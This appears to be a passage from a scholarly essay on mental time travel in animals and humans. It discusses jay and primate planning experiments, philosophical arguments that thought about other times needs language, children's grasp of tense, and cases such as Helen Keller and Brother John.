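Also in 2007, Correia, Dickinson and Clayton tried to separate what jays want now from what they will want later. A jay that has just eaten a lot of one food loses interest in that food but will still eat others. The experimenters therefore fed a bird pine nuts, let it store both pine nuts and kibble, and then fed it kibble before it came back for its stores. The bird would want kibble while storing food but pine nuts when it came back. The jays came to store the food they would want later. Lucy Cheke and Clayton later reported a similar result in Eurasian jays.

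If the jays anticipated that they would want pine nuts, the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis is false. But these birds went through the procedure more than once. Amodio and colleagues point out that a bird that finds its pine nuts when it wants them may remember hiding them there, and so become more likely to do the same next time, without anticipating what it will want. This requires quite a good memory, since the bird has to connect its success with something it did some time before. The explanation doesn't apply to Raby's birds, which had no earlier stores to find.

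Brea and colleagues built this kind of learning into their simulation, along with the effect of hunger in a particular place. They compared it with a second simulation that plans by replaying remembered events and predicting what is likely to happen next. The first did at least as well as the second across 28 published experiments, 11 of them on planning. However, they adjusted each simulation separately for each experiment, which makes the comparison less decisive. When they used the same settings throughout, neither simulation reproduced how much the results varied between experiments.

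Evidence from other animals is also mixed. Davies and Clayton report that squirrel monkeys passed a test of acting for a future need, but rats and rhesus macaques seemed to fail. Critics doubt that the squirrel monkeys needed foresight to pass.

### Repeating the jay experiments

*Dimensions of corvid consciousness* (2025) reports that Canada jays, which also store food, did not put more of it where they expected no breakfast. They may differ from scrub jays, or the scrub jay result may have been a fluke. Brea and colleagues suggest that six Canada jays may have been too few to show the effect. They simulated published experiments with the original numbers of birds and reproduced the most important statistical results only about half the time. With ten times as many birds, they did so 85 to 90 per cent of the time. If real jays are like the simulated ones, experiments this small will often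 fail to repeat even a real effect. But such small experiments are also weak evidence when they succeed.

Amodio and colleagues designed an experiment on Eurasian jays in which planning and Shettleworth's explanation would lead to opposite results. Over nine mornings, each jay visited compartments A, B and C in rotation, while its food alternated daily between, say, peanuts and macadamia nuts. It therefore found peanuts in A on days 1 and 7 and macadamias there on day 4. If the pattern continued, it would find macadamias in A on day 10. A jay planning for day 10 should store peanuts in A, whereas a jay just spreading its food about should store macadamias there, because it had found them there less often than peanuts.

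The six jays did neither. They had favourite foods but showed no consistent preference for where to store them, and one bird stored nothing. The researchers then tried an easier version, in which mornings with food alternated with mornings without it, but the jays still showed no preference for any compartment.

These results are weak evidence against Shettleworth's explanation, and about equally weak evidence against planning, because the birds had to track a three-day cycle and a two-day cycle at once. Many people might miss such a pattern if nobody told them to look for it.

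Other findings about the same species have also been hard to repeat. *Little evidence that Eurasian jays protect their caches by responding to cues* (2021) reports two experiments on whether jays hide food differently depending on what a watching bird can see and wants to eat. Neither found the effects expected from earlier work, although the methods were very similar. A commentary, *The elusive perspective of a food thief*, criticizes the small samples typical of the field and the tendency to leave negative results unpublished. If researchers have published mainly their successes, the published jay experiments will make planning look better supported than it is.

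### Preparing for two possible futures

The woman with the toothache doesn't know whether she will need a filling or an extraction, so she may arrange for both. She is thinking of two futures, only one of which can happen. Redshaw writes this as {present{futures}}.

In 2016, Redshaw and Suddendorf published a simple test of this ability. An experimenter drops a reward into a tube shaped like an upside-down Y, and it falls out of one of two openings. The only way to be sure of catching it is to put a hand under each opening. Four-year-olds did this straight away and kept doing it. Two-year-olds and great apes usually covered only one opening.

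As *Young children's capacity to imagine and prepare* explains, the test needs few words, and covering the second opening takes almost no effort. But a child or an ape might fail for reasons unrelated to uncertainty, such as trouble preparing for two outcomes of any kind or using both hands at once.

Redshaw and Suddendorf (2024) answer some of these concerns in *Can chimpanzees conceive of mutually exclusive future possibilities?* Of the 14 apes and monkeys in their experiments, five covered both openings at some point without training, so they were capable of the action. But all five went back to covering one, as if they had not understood why covering both would always work.

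In a 2018 experiment, Megan Lambert and Mathias Osvath gave chimpanzees two parallel tubes. The chimpanzees covered both openings on 24.4 per cent of trials when a reward came down each tube at once, but on only 3.4 per cent when a single reward could come down either tube. Covering two openings was hard for them, since they mostly failed to do it even with two rewards, but this difficulty can't explain why they did it much less often with one.

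Jan Engelmann and colleagues reported more success in 2023 with a different design. Chimpanzees saw food on two platforms and could hold one or both steady to stop a falling stone from tipping the food off. The stone dropped through either a straight tube above one platform or a forked tube with an opening above each. The chimpanzees held both platforms on 72 per cent of trials with the forked tube and 49 per cent with the straight one.

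Engelmann's team concluded that chimpanzees prepare for alternative outcomes. Redshaw and Suddendorf reply that the chimpanzees may just have wanted both pieces of food, and paid more attention to the second when there was an opening above it. On the first trial, eight of 16 chimpanzees held both platforms with the forked tube and seven with the straight one. Most of the difference between the tubes therefore came from later trials, when the chimpanzees had had a chance to learn. In a related study, Engelmann's team found no compelling evidence that chimpanzees could reason that a reward must be in one place if it is not in another.

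Hope, Dittakul and colleagues (2025), in *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?*, gave the forked-tube test to 12 elephants, each of which could cover both openings by bending its trunk into a scoop. Eight did so at least once, but only Nammei, a 16-year-old, did so with any consistency, and she first tried it after 205 trials. When later tested alone, she covered both openings on 46 per cent of trials and got the food on 61.5 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent she could expect from covering one. Nammei seems to have learned gradually that the scoop worked, because an elephant that suddenly understood the problem would probably not have needed so many trials or gone back so often to covering one opening.

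Redshaw and Suddendorf suggest that an animal may represent the reward coming out on the left and also represent it coming out on the right, without understanding that exactly one of these will happen. This fits recordings from rats' brains, in which activity in the hippocampus can switch rapidly back and forth between representing two routes the rat might take.

### Future needs and future times

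There is good evidence that apes, ravens and crows save or choose objects that they can use later, and three crows matched their choice to a particular problem. It is much less certain that any animal acts for a need it doesn't yet have, because the best evidence comes from a few small experiments on jays that researchers have struggled to repeat. There is even weaker evidence that animals prepare for two outcomes while understanding that only one can happen.

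Even a decisive refutation of the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis would not show that animals represent the future. A jay might store food where it will be hungry tomorrow just because it has been hungry there before. A person can also think about the future without anticipating a new need. A woman who is in pain on Wednesday and buys enough painkillers to last until Friday is certainly thinking about Friday, though her need will be the same then as it is now.

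A test of whether animals represent the future should therefore make the future *situation* different from the present one, whether or not the need is different. Suppose a crow has learned, with other boxes, that a blue card means the experimenters will swap the box next door after half an hour. It sees the platform box there, and then a blue card showing that the dispenser will replace it. If the crow expects to go back after an hour, it should take the hook for the dispenser. That choice alone wouldn't be enough, since the crow might simply have updated its model of the present from "platform" to "dispenser" when it saw the card. But if another signal meant that it could go back in five minutes, it should take the stone for the platform instead. A crow that chose correctly in both cases, without having practised with these boxes and signals together, could apparently represent both what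 was next door now and what would be there later.

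## Does thinking about yesterday and tomorrow need language?

To pass the test with the blue card, a crow would have to represent a box that will be next door but isn't there yet. Some philosophers think that no crow could do this, because only creatures with a language can think about other times. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked whether a dog that believes its master is at the door can also believe that he will come the day after tomorrow. He then asked what the dog can't do, and how we do it. This is hard to answer, because a woman with a dentist's appointment on Friday may believe all day Wednesday that she will be there without picturing the chair or doing anything to prepare. The obvious difference between her and the dog is that she can tell someone about the appointment.

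Thoughts about other times might *require* language, so that creatures without it couldn't have them. Language might only *help*, by making such thoughts easier to form, remember or connect. Or it might merely *express* thoughts that people would have had anyway. Zhang and Hudson (2018) explain in *The Development of Temporal Concepts* that Katherine Nelson drew similar distinctions for children. If concepts of past, present and future are innate, or mature independently of language, a child's first past tenses only express them. Nelson herself thought that children construct these concepts, and that hearing words such as "yesterday" helps them notice distinctions they might otherwise miss.

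### The dog and its bone

Jonathan Bennett argued in his book *Rationality* (1964) that beliefs about the past require language. Hoerl (2008), in *On Being Stuck in Time*, sets out the argument, which starts from a dog that digs up a bone it buried some time ago:

1. We may want to explain the digging by saying that the dog believes it buried a bone there.
2. This belief would give the dog no reason to dig unless it also believed something general, such as that buried bones stay where they are.
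3. The digging is therefore evidence only for the two beliefs together.
4. To credit the dog with two beliefs, we would have to be able to tell them apart by what each one does.
5. So the digging gives us no grounds for crediting the dog with a belief about the past, rather than just the belief that there is a bone there.

People can separate the two beliefs by talking. The woman can say that she put soup in the cupboard on Thursday while admitting that her husband may have eaten it, so she can express a belief about the past without relying on a belief that soup stays put. In *Preface of second edition of Rationality*, Bennett (1986) recalls concluding that our ability to think beyond what is present and particular sets us apart from other animals.

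In 1976, Bennett criticised his own argument. He suggested that a wordless animal might show a separate belief about the past if that belief combined with different general beliefs to produce different behaviour. Suppose a dog sees a neighbour bury a bone at noon. It might later dig there because buried bones stay put, and follow the neighbour because people who have one bone often have more. Peter Smith replied in 1982 that even a range of behaviour like this doesn't require a belief about the past. The dog could have formed two beliefs at noon, that there is a bone in the ground and that the neighbour has bones, and kept them. Hoerl accepts Smith's reply, and by 1986 Bennett thought he had given up the argument too hastily.

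Smith's reply works less well if the animal learns the general fact after the event. The jays that learned how soon their food spoils only after storing it could not have drawn the right conclusion at the time, so they must have kept some information that they could combine with the later lesson. But this may have been information about the food's present state, such as "these worms are two days old". The rats that unexpectedly had to choose the third-last odour they had met are a harder case for Bennett, because an odour's place in a sequence isn't a fact about how the maze is now. He could still say that the rats kept a list without taking it to be about the past.

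Bennett argued that no wordless behaviour could show a belief about the past, and concluded that wordless creatures have no such beliefs. Even if he is right about behaviour, the conclusion does not follow. It is plausible only if having a belief means being disposed to show it. Someone who thinks beliefs are states of the brain could look for other evidence of them.

Bennett had also used the argument to support a claim about self-awareness. He reasoned that anyone who thinks "I think…" has a concept of herself as something with a past, and so must be able to make judgements about the past. He later saw that this was mistaken, because a thought about something that has a past need not be about its past. A dog that could think "I am in pain" might therefore have no idea that it was in pain yesterday.

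Hoerl uses Bennett's argument to make sense of the idea that animals are stuck in the present, but does not think speech is the only way to show otherwise. A man waiting for his starter in a restaurant can imagine that he is already eating dessert, like the people at the next table, or that he is eating it in an hour's time. The pictures in his mind might be identical, so imagination alone can't explain how he understands that the dessert is still to come. Hoerl suggests that the man understands this partly by grasping what has to happen first.

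Cristina Atance's experiment with an ant costume seems to test for this kind of understanding. A child who puts on the costume's head first can't get the body over the antennae. Children have no routine for dressing up as ants, so a child who gets it right the first time has to work out the order. This requires no speech, and an animal could in principle do something similar. A crow that uses a short stick to fetch a long one isn't a clear example, because it can't use the long stick until it has fetched it, whereas the child has both parts of the costume in front of her and has to see why the body goes on first.

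### Beliefs, concepts and tenses

In 1982, Donald Davidson made the more sweeping claim that creatures without language have no beliefs at all. As Roskies (2015) explains in *Davidson on Believers*, Davidson argued that anyone who has beliefs must have the concept of a belief. He thought surprise was a sign of having this concept, since someone who is surprised realises that things are not as she took them to be. He also thought we learn the difference between how things are and how we take them to be only by communicating with other people about the same things.

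Murphy's teaching notes, *Donald Davidson*, illustrate the last step with two monkeys that scream at lions. In poor light, one of them reacts to a lion as if it were a gazelle, which gives the other an example of a mistake. A monkey on its own might also react wrongly, but it would never realise that it had. Murphy suggests that Davidson's argument explains another of Wittgenstein's remarks, that a dog can expect its master to beat it but not to beat it tomorrow. But the argument can't explain this, because if it works, the dog can't believe that its master is about to beat it now, either.

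Roskies thinks a creature can have beliefs without having a concept of belief that requires language. Suppose that having the concept means understanding that someone else has a false belief. Most children fail the standard tests of this until about four, but a two-year-old who says she thinks the ball is under the bed surely already believes something. If having the concept only means understanding that the world may differ from how one takes it to be, Roskies thinks infants have it before they can talk. In 1992, Karen Wynn showed five-month-olds two toys going behind a screen, one after the other. The babies looked longer when the screen came down to reveal only one toy.

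Looking longer is weak evidence that a baby realises she was wrong, because she might merely detect a mismatch. But Davidson did not have good evidence that babies do not realise this. Roskies also objects that people acting together could learn from one another, without talking, that they can be wrong.

José Luis Bermúdez, like Bennett, holds that thoughts in the past or future tense require language, although his book *Thinking without Words* (2003) defends the view that some animals and infants think. Butterfill (2004), in *Review of Thinking without Words by Jose Luis Bermudez*, explains that Bermúdez treats tenses in the same way as "not" and "every". On this account, to think that it *was* raining, one must be able to think about the thought that it is raining, and about how its truth is related to the truth of other thoughts. To think about a thought, one has to hold it in mind in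 some form, and Bermudez (2007), in *The Limits of Thinking Without Words*, claims that only sentences of a public language can provide that form.

Butterfill thinks Bermúdez has not adequately explained or defended either step. Someone who thinks that the cat isn't here is thinking about the cat, and Bermúdez does not explain why this requires an ability to think about the truth of thoughts. Similarly, someone who thinks that it was raining seems to be thinking about the weather. Bermúdez also reaches his conclusion about sentences by ruling out the alternatives, but he admits that we have little idea what form wordless thought takes, so he can hardly have ruled out every alternative.

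Bermúdez's position may still be partly right. He allows animals a simpler kind of negation, which applies to a property rather than a whole thought. An ape might think of a cup as empty, for example, without being able to think that it is *not the case* that the cup is full. We could say something similar about time. A jay might think of its worms as old without being able to think that it *was the case* that they were fresh. The jay would then be sensitive to the past in a way that Bennett's dog need not be, but it would not be thinking about another time.

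None of these arguments proves that thoughts about other times require language, though Bennett's shows why such thoughts are hard to detect in a creature that can't talk.

### Did language or mental time travel come first?

Psychologists have mostly asked how language and memory might have influenced each other in evolution and in a child's life. In *Space, time, and language*, Corballis (2018) argues that mental time travel is far older than language, and that language evolved as a way of sharing it. In 1997 he and Suddendorf had thought that only humans could travel mentally in time, but he changed his mind, mainly because of replay in the rat's hippocampus.

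Corballis thinks the way this part of the brain works could also explain how people produce endlessly many sentences from a limited stock of words. Cells next to the hippocampus form groups, and each group can be in several states. Four groups with ten states each would have 10,000 combinations. If the brain builds imagined scenes by combining elements in this way, the variety of language may come from the variety of scenes people describe. Noam Chomsky, by contrast, holds that the ability to combine symbols without limit is unique to humans and appeared in a single step within the past 100,000 years.

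Having a large number of possible scenes would not by itself, however, enable a rat to think of any of them as past. Corballis also mentions "time cells" in rats, whose activity reflects when events happened relative to one another, but a brain can carry such information without representing an event as over. His evidence therefore gives some support to the view that language merely expresses our thoughts about events, but it is much less informative about thoughts that place events in the past or the future.

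Mahr and Csibra (2018), in *Why do we remember?*, propose that the kind of memory people have serves communication. Like Keven, they distinguish event memory from episodic memory, in which someone represents both the event and the fact that she knows about it because she experienced it. They argue that this is useful because we need reasons when we want to convince somebody else. Otherwise, a mind can usually keep a conclusion and discard the evidence, since storing the reasons for everything we believe would take far too much room.

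In one example, a couple are out for a walk when Jenny worries that they left the oven on. John says he remembers that they turned it off. This reassures her more than if he had said only that they turned it off, because he is claiming to know first-hand and risking his reputation if he is wrong. In one study, young Maya children were more likely to believe someone who claimed to have seen which way a hen went than someone who gave no reason. About a quarter of known languages have grammatical markers that show how a speaker knows what she is saying.

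These examples show that remembering is useful in conversation, but it could have had other uses first. In *Enhanced action control as a prior function of episodic memory*, Rau and Botterill (2018) think that it helped people control their actions before it helped them persuade anyone. *Why might animals remember?* lists functions that involve no communication. For example, a bird that lays its eggs in other birds' nests needs to remember where and when those birds started building. De Brigard and Gessell (2018) object that some kinds of imagining also involve the attitude that Mahr and Csibra think is unique to remembering.

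Mahr and Csibra do not claim to describe how episodic memory evolved or how it develops in children. Their theory also doesn't imply that such memory requires language. If people remember as they do because their ancestors argued about the past, someone who never learned to speak might still have inherited that kind of memory.

Nelson and Robyn Fivush focus more on childhood. Nelson (1993), in *The Psychological and Social Origins of Autobiographical Memory*, says that talking about an event helps a child keep the memory only once she can treat another person's words as a version of her own experience. According to Schechtman (2026), in *Defending the narrative self*, Fivush accepts that babies and other animals remember particular events, but thinks that children have to learn to organise these memories into a personal history by talking with adults.

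Suppose a boy says "strawberries" at bedtime. His father might reply that they bought the strawberries at the shop, that his sister was sad when he wouldn't share them, and that they could have some more on his birthday cake. The boy remembered only strawberries, but his father's reply adds what happened before and after, how his sister felt and what may happen later. Fivush thinks many such conversations gradually give him a sense of himself as someone with a past and a future. If so, language helps produce autonoetic consciousness as well as report it.

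Nelson's recordings of a girl called Emily seem to support this view, but we would expect the same pattern if her memory stayed the same while she got better at talking. Over 15 months, beginning shortly before she turned two, Emily's parents recorded her talking with them at bedtime and then to herself before she fell asleep. At first she mentioned brief events in no particular order. Later she described longer ones, explained what caused what, and talked about her own and other people's thoughts and feelings. A child's stories are a poor guide to how well she remembers, because the children who played with the Magic Shrinking Machine remembered far more than they could say.

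Differences between groups of adults provide better evidence. In *Culture and Language in the Emergence of Autobiographical Memory*, Fivush and Nelson (2004) relate the growth of such memory to developments in language, storytelling and children's understanding of themselves and others, all of which vary with culture and gender. Women tend to have earlier first memories than men, as do people in Western cultures compared with people in Asian cultures. These differences are hard to explain if the age of a first memory depends only on when the brain matures. But people used to telling stories about themselves may also be readier to report an early memory when a psychologist asks for one.

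These theories conflict less than they seem to. Corballis, Fivush, and Mahr and Csibra can all agree that a creature could represent a particular event without having words for it. They disagree about how a creature comes to be aware of the event as part of its own past. Corballis thinks this awareness may be very old, whereas Fivush thinks each child acquires it through conversation.

### What children say and what they understand

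Children start to use tenses years before they fully understand words such as "yesterday". Zhang and Hudson's review gives roughly these ages:

| What children do | Approximate age |
|---|---|
| Mark past and future in some of the things they say | 18 to 24 months |
| Point correctly to the shoe that someone "did tie" or "will tie" | 2 years |
| Say "tomorrow" | 2½ years |
| Say "yesterday" | 3 years |
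| Find a toy "from yesterday" and a toy "for tomorrow" | 4 years |
| Follow sentences that combine a tense with a time word | 5½ years |

By the age of three, children use tenses quite accurately. In one experiment, they saw a doll that had gone down a slide and an identical doll that was about to. The three-year-olds used a past tense in 70 per cent of their answers when asked what the first doll had done, and a future form in 87 per cent when asked what the second was going to do. But the children could see both dolls, so they could have answered correctly by noticing that one had finished sliding and the other hadn't started, without thinking about an earlier or later time. Some linguists believe that children's first past tenses mean only that an action is complete.

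Children can also use an expression before they know what it means. When Emily wanted her father to rock her, he often said he would do it for "just a minute". She later said, "Daddy came in just a minute and rocked me." She had learned when people said the phrase, but not that it referred to a length of time.

Whether children find "yesterday" easier or harder than "tomorrow" depends on the question. In one experiment, three- to five-year-olds heard that someone carved a pumpkin yesterday, or was going to carve it tomorrow, and had to say what it looked like now. They did better with "yesterday". In another, children saw a picture of a flower as it looked today and had to choose how it looked yesterday or would look tomorrow. This time they did better with "tomorrow". In both experiments, children found it easier to reason forwards, from an earlier time to a later one, so their mistakes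 can't all come from not knowing the words.

Children can also confuse past and future when the events are very familiar. William Friedman asked four-year-olds about meals after they had eaten breakfast but before lunch. About 75 per cent said that lunch was in the future, but only half said that breakfast was in the past, which is no better than guessing. Friedman thinks that young children often judge how near an event is without considering whether it has happened. In the weeks just after Halloween, most four-year-olds also said that it was coming soon. Zhang and Hudson warn that questions about recurring events can be ambiguous, since there will always be another Halloween.

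### Past selves, future needs and the order of events

At about four, children start to do better on several tests that require little or no talking. One is a delayed version of the mirror test. In a 1996 study, Daniel Povinelli and his colleagues secretly put a sticker on each child's head while filming her, and showed her the film a few minutes later. To reach for the sticker, she has to realise that the film shows her a short while ago and that the sticker is still on her head. Most children recognise themselves in a mirror by two, but *Young Children Understand the Normative Implications of Future-Directed Speech Acts* (Lohse, Gräfenhain and colleagues, 2014) reports that they begin to pass the delayed test only at around four.

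Four-year-olds are also likely to pass tests of saving and planning. A child might fail a spoon test because she can't think about going back to the problem, but she might also have forgotten the problem or be unable to resist a more attractive toy.

Other tests concern the order of events. McCormack and Hoerl have given children puzzles like the one about the painkillers, in which someone learns of two changes out of order. Hoerl reports that children under four or five typically do poorly on such tests.

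In another experiment, children watched a puppet walk past the cages in a toy zoo and photograph the kangaroo. At the end, the puppet's camera was missing. The puppet had used it at the kangaroo's cage, so it must have lost it later on the route. Four- and five-year-olds could work out where to look, but three-year-olds could not. The experimenters also asked children to put the camera somewhere in the zoo so that the puppet could photograph the kangaroo when it got there. Only five-year-olds did this well, while the younger children did no better than chance. A child has to see that the puppet must pass the camera before it reaches the kangaroo, much as the ant's body must go on before its head.

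Lohse and colleagues found that four-year-olds can also judge what people say about the future. A puppet either predicted that a hedgehog would send a toy bird down a slide or told it to do so. The hedgehog then sent down a fish instead. When the puppet had given an order, the children blamed the hedgehog more than the puppet. They blamed the puppet more often for a wrong prediction than for an ignored order, although after a wrong prediction they did not reliably blame the puppet more than the hedgehog. A child who says "You said it would be the bird, but you were wrong" is comparing what has just happened with what the puppet had said would happen. Speech may help her do this, because the puppet's words give her a definite prediction to remember.

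### Separating language from memory and self-control

Children's understanding of time words, their recognition of their past selves and their ability to prepare for the future all improve between the ages of three and five. Children who are better at thinking about the past also tend to be better at thinking about the future. For example, Lohse and colleagues cite a correlation between recognising oneself in a delayed film and giving up a small treat now for a bigger one later. But giving up a treat takes self-control as well as thought about the future. Over the same two years, children also become better at remembering instructions and understanding other people's minds. Two abilities can be correlated simply because both improve with age, just as taller children would do better on most of these tests without height being the cause.

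Researchers can test what language contributes by changing only the words in a task. In one study, children heard about a girl who went shopping yesterday and bought a toothbrush, and another who was going shopping tomorrow to buy one. They then had to say which girl had a toothbrush now. Four-year-olds did little better than guessing. When the experimenters told simpler stories that used "did" and "will" instead of "yesterday" and "tomorrow", four-year-olds performed better than chance. Some of the children who had seemed unable to reason about time had apparently not understood the story.

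Researchers can also remove the need to reason about time from a test while keeping its demands on memory and self-control the same. One team paired the search for a missing object with a similar task in which children only had to update their knowledge of where things were. Younger children passed the updating task but not the search. A general weakness in memory or attention would probably have made them fail both.

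Comparing languages is another way to look for an effect of words. Turkish speakers normally choose a different past-tense ending depending on whether they witnessed an event or learned of it indirectly. *Does evidentiality support source monitoring and false belief understanding?* compares Turkish- and English-speaking children for this reason. If having to choose an ending helps children remember how they know things, Turkish-speaking children should have an advantage, at least if the groups are otherwise alike. A similar study could compare children whose languages mark the future differently, using the camera and the zoo instead of questions about time.

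An experiment that taught children time words would be more decisive. Researchers could randomly assign three-year-olds to learn either "before", "after", "yesterday" and "tomorrow" or equally difficult words about space. If the children who learned the time words then did better on delayed self-recognition and on order puzzles without words, but no better on tests of memory and self-control, the words would probably have helped them to think about time. *Time in mind* similarly holds that language and culture "tune" how adults represent time.

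Even this result would not show that thinking about the past or future requires language, because the children might eventually have done it without the lessons. A crow passing the blue-card test would be strong evidence that language isn't required, but a crow failing would be only weak evidence that it is, because crows differ from us in many ways besides language. Adults who grew up without a language are a better comparison because they have had many years to develop memory and self-control.

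## What happens to the sense of time in people without language or without episodic memory?

Very few people grow up without a language, and they can describe what it was like only if they learn one later. One who did was Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing to an illness at 19 months. Shortly before she turned seven, she realised that the letters her teacher, Anne Sullivan, was spelling into her hand meant "water". In *The World I Live In*, Keller (1908) claims that she had no sense of time until then.

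### Helen Keller before words

In a chapter called "Before the Soul Dawn", Keller wrote, "My inner life, then, was a blank without past, present, or future." She said that she had felt anger, satisfaction and desire, but had never looked ahead or hoped for anything, and had not known that she existed. When she smelled rain, she ran to shut the window because she had learned to associate the smell with getting wet. She compared this to animals taking shelter. When she wanted ice cream, she tasted it on her tongue, felt the handle of the freezer turning in her hand, and made the sign for it.

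In another chapter, "Dreams and Reality", she says that waking and dreaming were much alike. One night she smelled bananas in a dream, and the next morning she went to the sideboard to look for them before she was dressed. A mind that only updated a model of the present might do the same if the dream had added bananas to the model.

If Keller was right, she had experiences without reflective self-awareness or any idea of other times. She says consciousness began for her when she learned the words "I" and "me", but she can't have meant experience, since she had already felt anger.

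Her evidence is thin, however. She says she can tell from a bodily memory, which she calls "tactual", that she never wrinkled her forehead in thought. But people often think without frowning, and she may have had hopes that she doesn't remember.

In letters quoted in The New York Review of Books, Keller told William James that she could remember crying when she had looked for something good to eat and not found it, but could not remember the disappointment. James replied that he had no explanation and was "quite disconcerted, professionally speaking". Keller still took the crying as a sign that she had been disappointed. Other things she did might likewise be signs that she was thinking about the past or the future.

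Keller's *The Story of My Life* (1903) describes several incidents in which she may have been thinking ahead. She could tell from her mother's and aunt's clothes that they were going out, and begged to go too. When she and the cook's daughter, Martha Washington, found guinea-fowl eggs in the grass, Keller insisted on carrying them home and made signs that Martha might fall and break them. After Sullivan arrived, Keller locked Sullivan in her room, hid the key under a wardrobe and did not produce it for months.

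Most of this doesn't require a thought about another time. Keller could have learned to associate certain clothes with outings. She had already enjoyed locking her mother in the pantry and feeling the pounding on the door, so she had reason to lock up Sullivan too. She could find the key again as long as she still knew it was under the wardrobe, and by then she also knew many words. The eggs are better evidence, because she seems to have been warning Martha about something that had not happened. But the word "might" comes from the adult Keller. The child may only have refused to give eggs to a girl she associated with broken ones.

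Keller also describes the same act differently in the two books. In the first, she is six and on a train with a doll made of towels, and it bothers her that the doll has no eyes. She has a "bright idea", searches under the seat for her aunt's cape, pulls two beads off it and gets her aunt to sew them on. In the second, she lists putting bead eyes on a doll among the things she did by "aping others", although in the first version she had nobody to copy. Keller's mother, who had watched her grow up, objected to "Before the Soul Dawn" because it painted such a dire picture of those years. An essay in Nautilus also concludes from the first book that Keller's mind was wide awake before she learned words.

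The first book does support the second in one respect. Keller says that on the day she discovered words, she lay in bed that night going over the day's joys and, for the first time, longed for the next day to come. But the day had been unusually good, so she may have had more to look forward to.

Keller had some language before Sullivan came. She had heard people talk for 19 months and had begun to talk herself before her illness, and afterward she still said "wah-wah" for water. She nodded for "yes", shook her head for "no", and pulled or pushed people to say "come" or "go". Blindness and deafness may have affected her sense of time more than the lack of words did. She called her life in those years "dayless", and a child who can't see or hear misses many of the signs that a new day has begun.

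Keller wrote both books at least 15 years later, partly from what her family had told her, and she warned that what adults suppose they thought as children may be quite wrong. Still, some of her memories are hard to reconcile with Simcock and Hayne's suggestion that experiences a child can't put into words never become part of the child's autobiographical memory. For example, she describes setting her clothes alight when she tried to dry her apron over the hearth, before she had words for what happened. Unless she got the whole story from her family, she remembered it without words and described it later.

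### Ildefonso and home signers

Ildefonso, a deaf man, went without a language for much longer than Keller. He learned his first language, American Sign Language, at 27. *From Languageless Interaction to Enlanguaged Interaction* (Mackenzie, 1999), a philosophical study of Ildefonso's case, relies mainly on *A Man Without Words*, a book by Ildefonso's teacher, Susan Schaller.

Time was one of the hardest things to teach Ildefonso, according to Grab the Lapels' 2021 review of *A Man Without Words*. Even after he had learned to sign quite well, he still got lost when one sentence referred to too many different times, according to an interview quoted in an online post, *Ildefonso*.

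Ildefonso may never have learned to think of times as forming a line, or he may only have had trouble with that kind of sentence, like the four-year-olds who did better on the toothbrush puzzle once the stories were simpler. A puzzle that needs few words, such as working out where in the zoo the puppet lost its camera, would have better tested whether he could reason about time.

Many deaf children with hearing parents invent their own gestures, called home signs, as Keller did. Jill Morford and Susan Goldin-Meadow reported in 1997 that such children use these gestures to refer to absent things and events, although they start later and do so less often than hearing children. This is better evidence than Keller's recollections because the children were observed while they still had no other language. It suggests that a child can communicate about what is absent without learning words like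 "yesterday" from adults. But home signs are themselves a simple kind of language, so the study does not show what a child could think without any language.

### Brother John

Adults who temporarily lose their language can describe the experience soon afterwards, and doctors can observe them while it lasts. Lecours and Joanette (1980), in *Linguistic and other Psychological Aspects of Paroxysmal Aphasia*, describe a 50-year-old member of a religious order whom they call Brother John. His epilepsy caused long spells of aphasia (a loss of language due to a disturbance in the brain) 12 to 15 times a year. These spells lasted between one and 11 hours, and he could stay awake and conscious throughout. At their height, he could not speak or read, or even tell French, his own language, from a foreign one.

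One of these spells reached its height just as Brother John's train from Italy to Switzerland arrived in a small town he had never visited. He collected his suitcases, showed his ticket and left the station. He found a hotel, although he could not read the signs, and showed the receptionist his medical bracelet, but the receptionist turned him away. He got a room at a second hotel, where he handed over his passport, open at the page with the details needed for registration. Later he got hungry and found the restaurant. He could not read the menu, so he pointed to a line where he expected the main courses to be. The waiter brought fish, which he disliked. He slept until the spell was over, then went down and explained everything to the receptionist.

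Some of this required little thought about the future. Brother John had probably realized before the spell that the next stop was his, and he could have dealt with each problem at the hotels as it came up. Other spells are better evidence that he thought ahead. Once, when friends were visiting, he managed to get a colleague to take them to the cafeteria and keep them company through dinner. He could carry out instructions doctors had given him days or weeks earlier, such as recording his own speech, although he could not repeat them even to himself. He also knew during spells that his language would come back, and he kept a small radio within reach to check how much he could understand.

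Brother John therefore seems to have represented a future different from his present. He was also aware of himself, since he wept over his isolation and tried to hide his condition from people who did not need to know. When the telephone rang during one spell, he shouted "Allo!" louder and louder so that the caller would think the line was bad.

Brother John told the doctors that he had as much trouble finding words when talking silently to himself as when speaking, but that he could still think clearly. The doctors could not check his inner speech, so he may still have been using words that he could not say aloud. They could check his arithmetic. About three hours into one spell, when his language was coming back but he still had obvious trouble speaking and writing, he got 11 of 12 written problems right, including 13 × 21.

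This is only one patient, and the story about the hotels is his own account. The doctors tested him less thoroughly at the height of a spell than they did later. More importantly, he had talked and read for decades, so language may have helped him develop abilities that he could later use without it. His case counts against the view that we need words *whenever* we think about the future, but not against Katherine Nelson's view that children need words to *learn* to think about it.

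Studies of people with long-lasting aphasia have the same limitation. In 2000, Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal reported that a man who could barely use or understand sentences could still reason about causes and about other people's false beliefs. In 2005, Varley and colleagues described three men who had trouble telling "the man killed the lion" from "the lion killed the man" but could tell 5 − 10 from 10 − 5. These results show that adults can reason in complex ways with very little grammar. But none of these tests required the men to place events in the past or the future, and they too had learned to talk as children.

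### Jill Bolte Taylor

Jill Bolte Taylor, an American brain scientist, also lost her language when a blood vessel burst in the left side of her brain in December 1996, but she describes a quite different experience. In Radiolab's *A World Without Words* (2010), she says her inner voice came and went that morning. One moment she was telling herself that she had to get help, and the next she felt light and free of worry. By the afternoon she had no language at all and did not know her name or who her mother was. Her mind was silent, she felt joy, and "it was all of the present moment". She could not tell where she ended and the rest of the world began.

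Taylor thinks that losing language contributed a lot to this, because language constantly reminds us who we are. Morin (2009), in *Self-awareness deficits following loss of inner speech*, likewise argues that losing her inner speech damaged her self-awareness in general. Mount Royal University's *Do we all have a 'little voice' in our head?* adds that other people who lost their inner voice after a stroke have reported trouble naming their emotions and remembering their past.

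In a reply to Morin, *Self-awareness without inner speech* (2009) objects that Taylor seems to have lost only parts of her self-awareness, and that she describes being aware of herself without inner speech. For example, she says she experienced herself as a collection of beautiful cells. It is hard to see how she could have had that experience without any awareness of herself. However, she may have put it into words only later, as people do when they say their self vanished during meditation.

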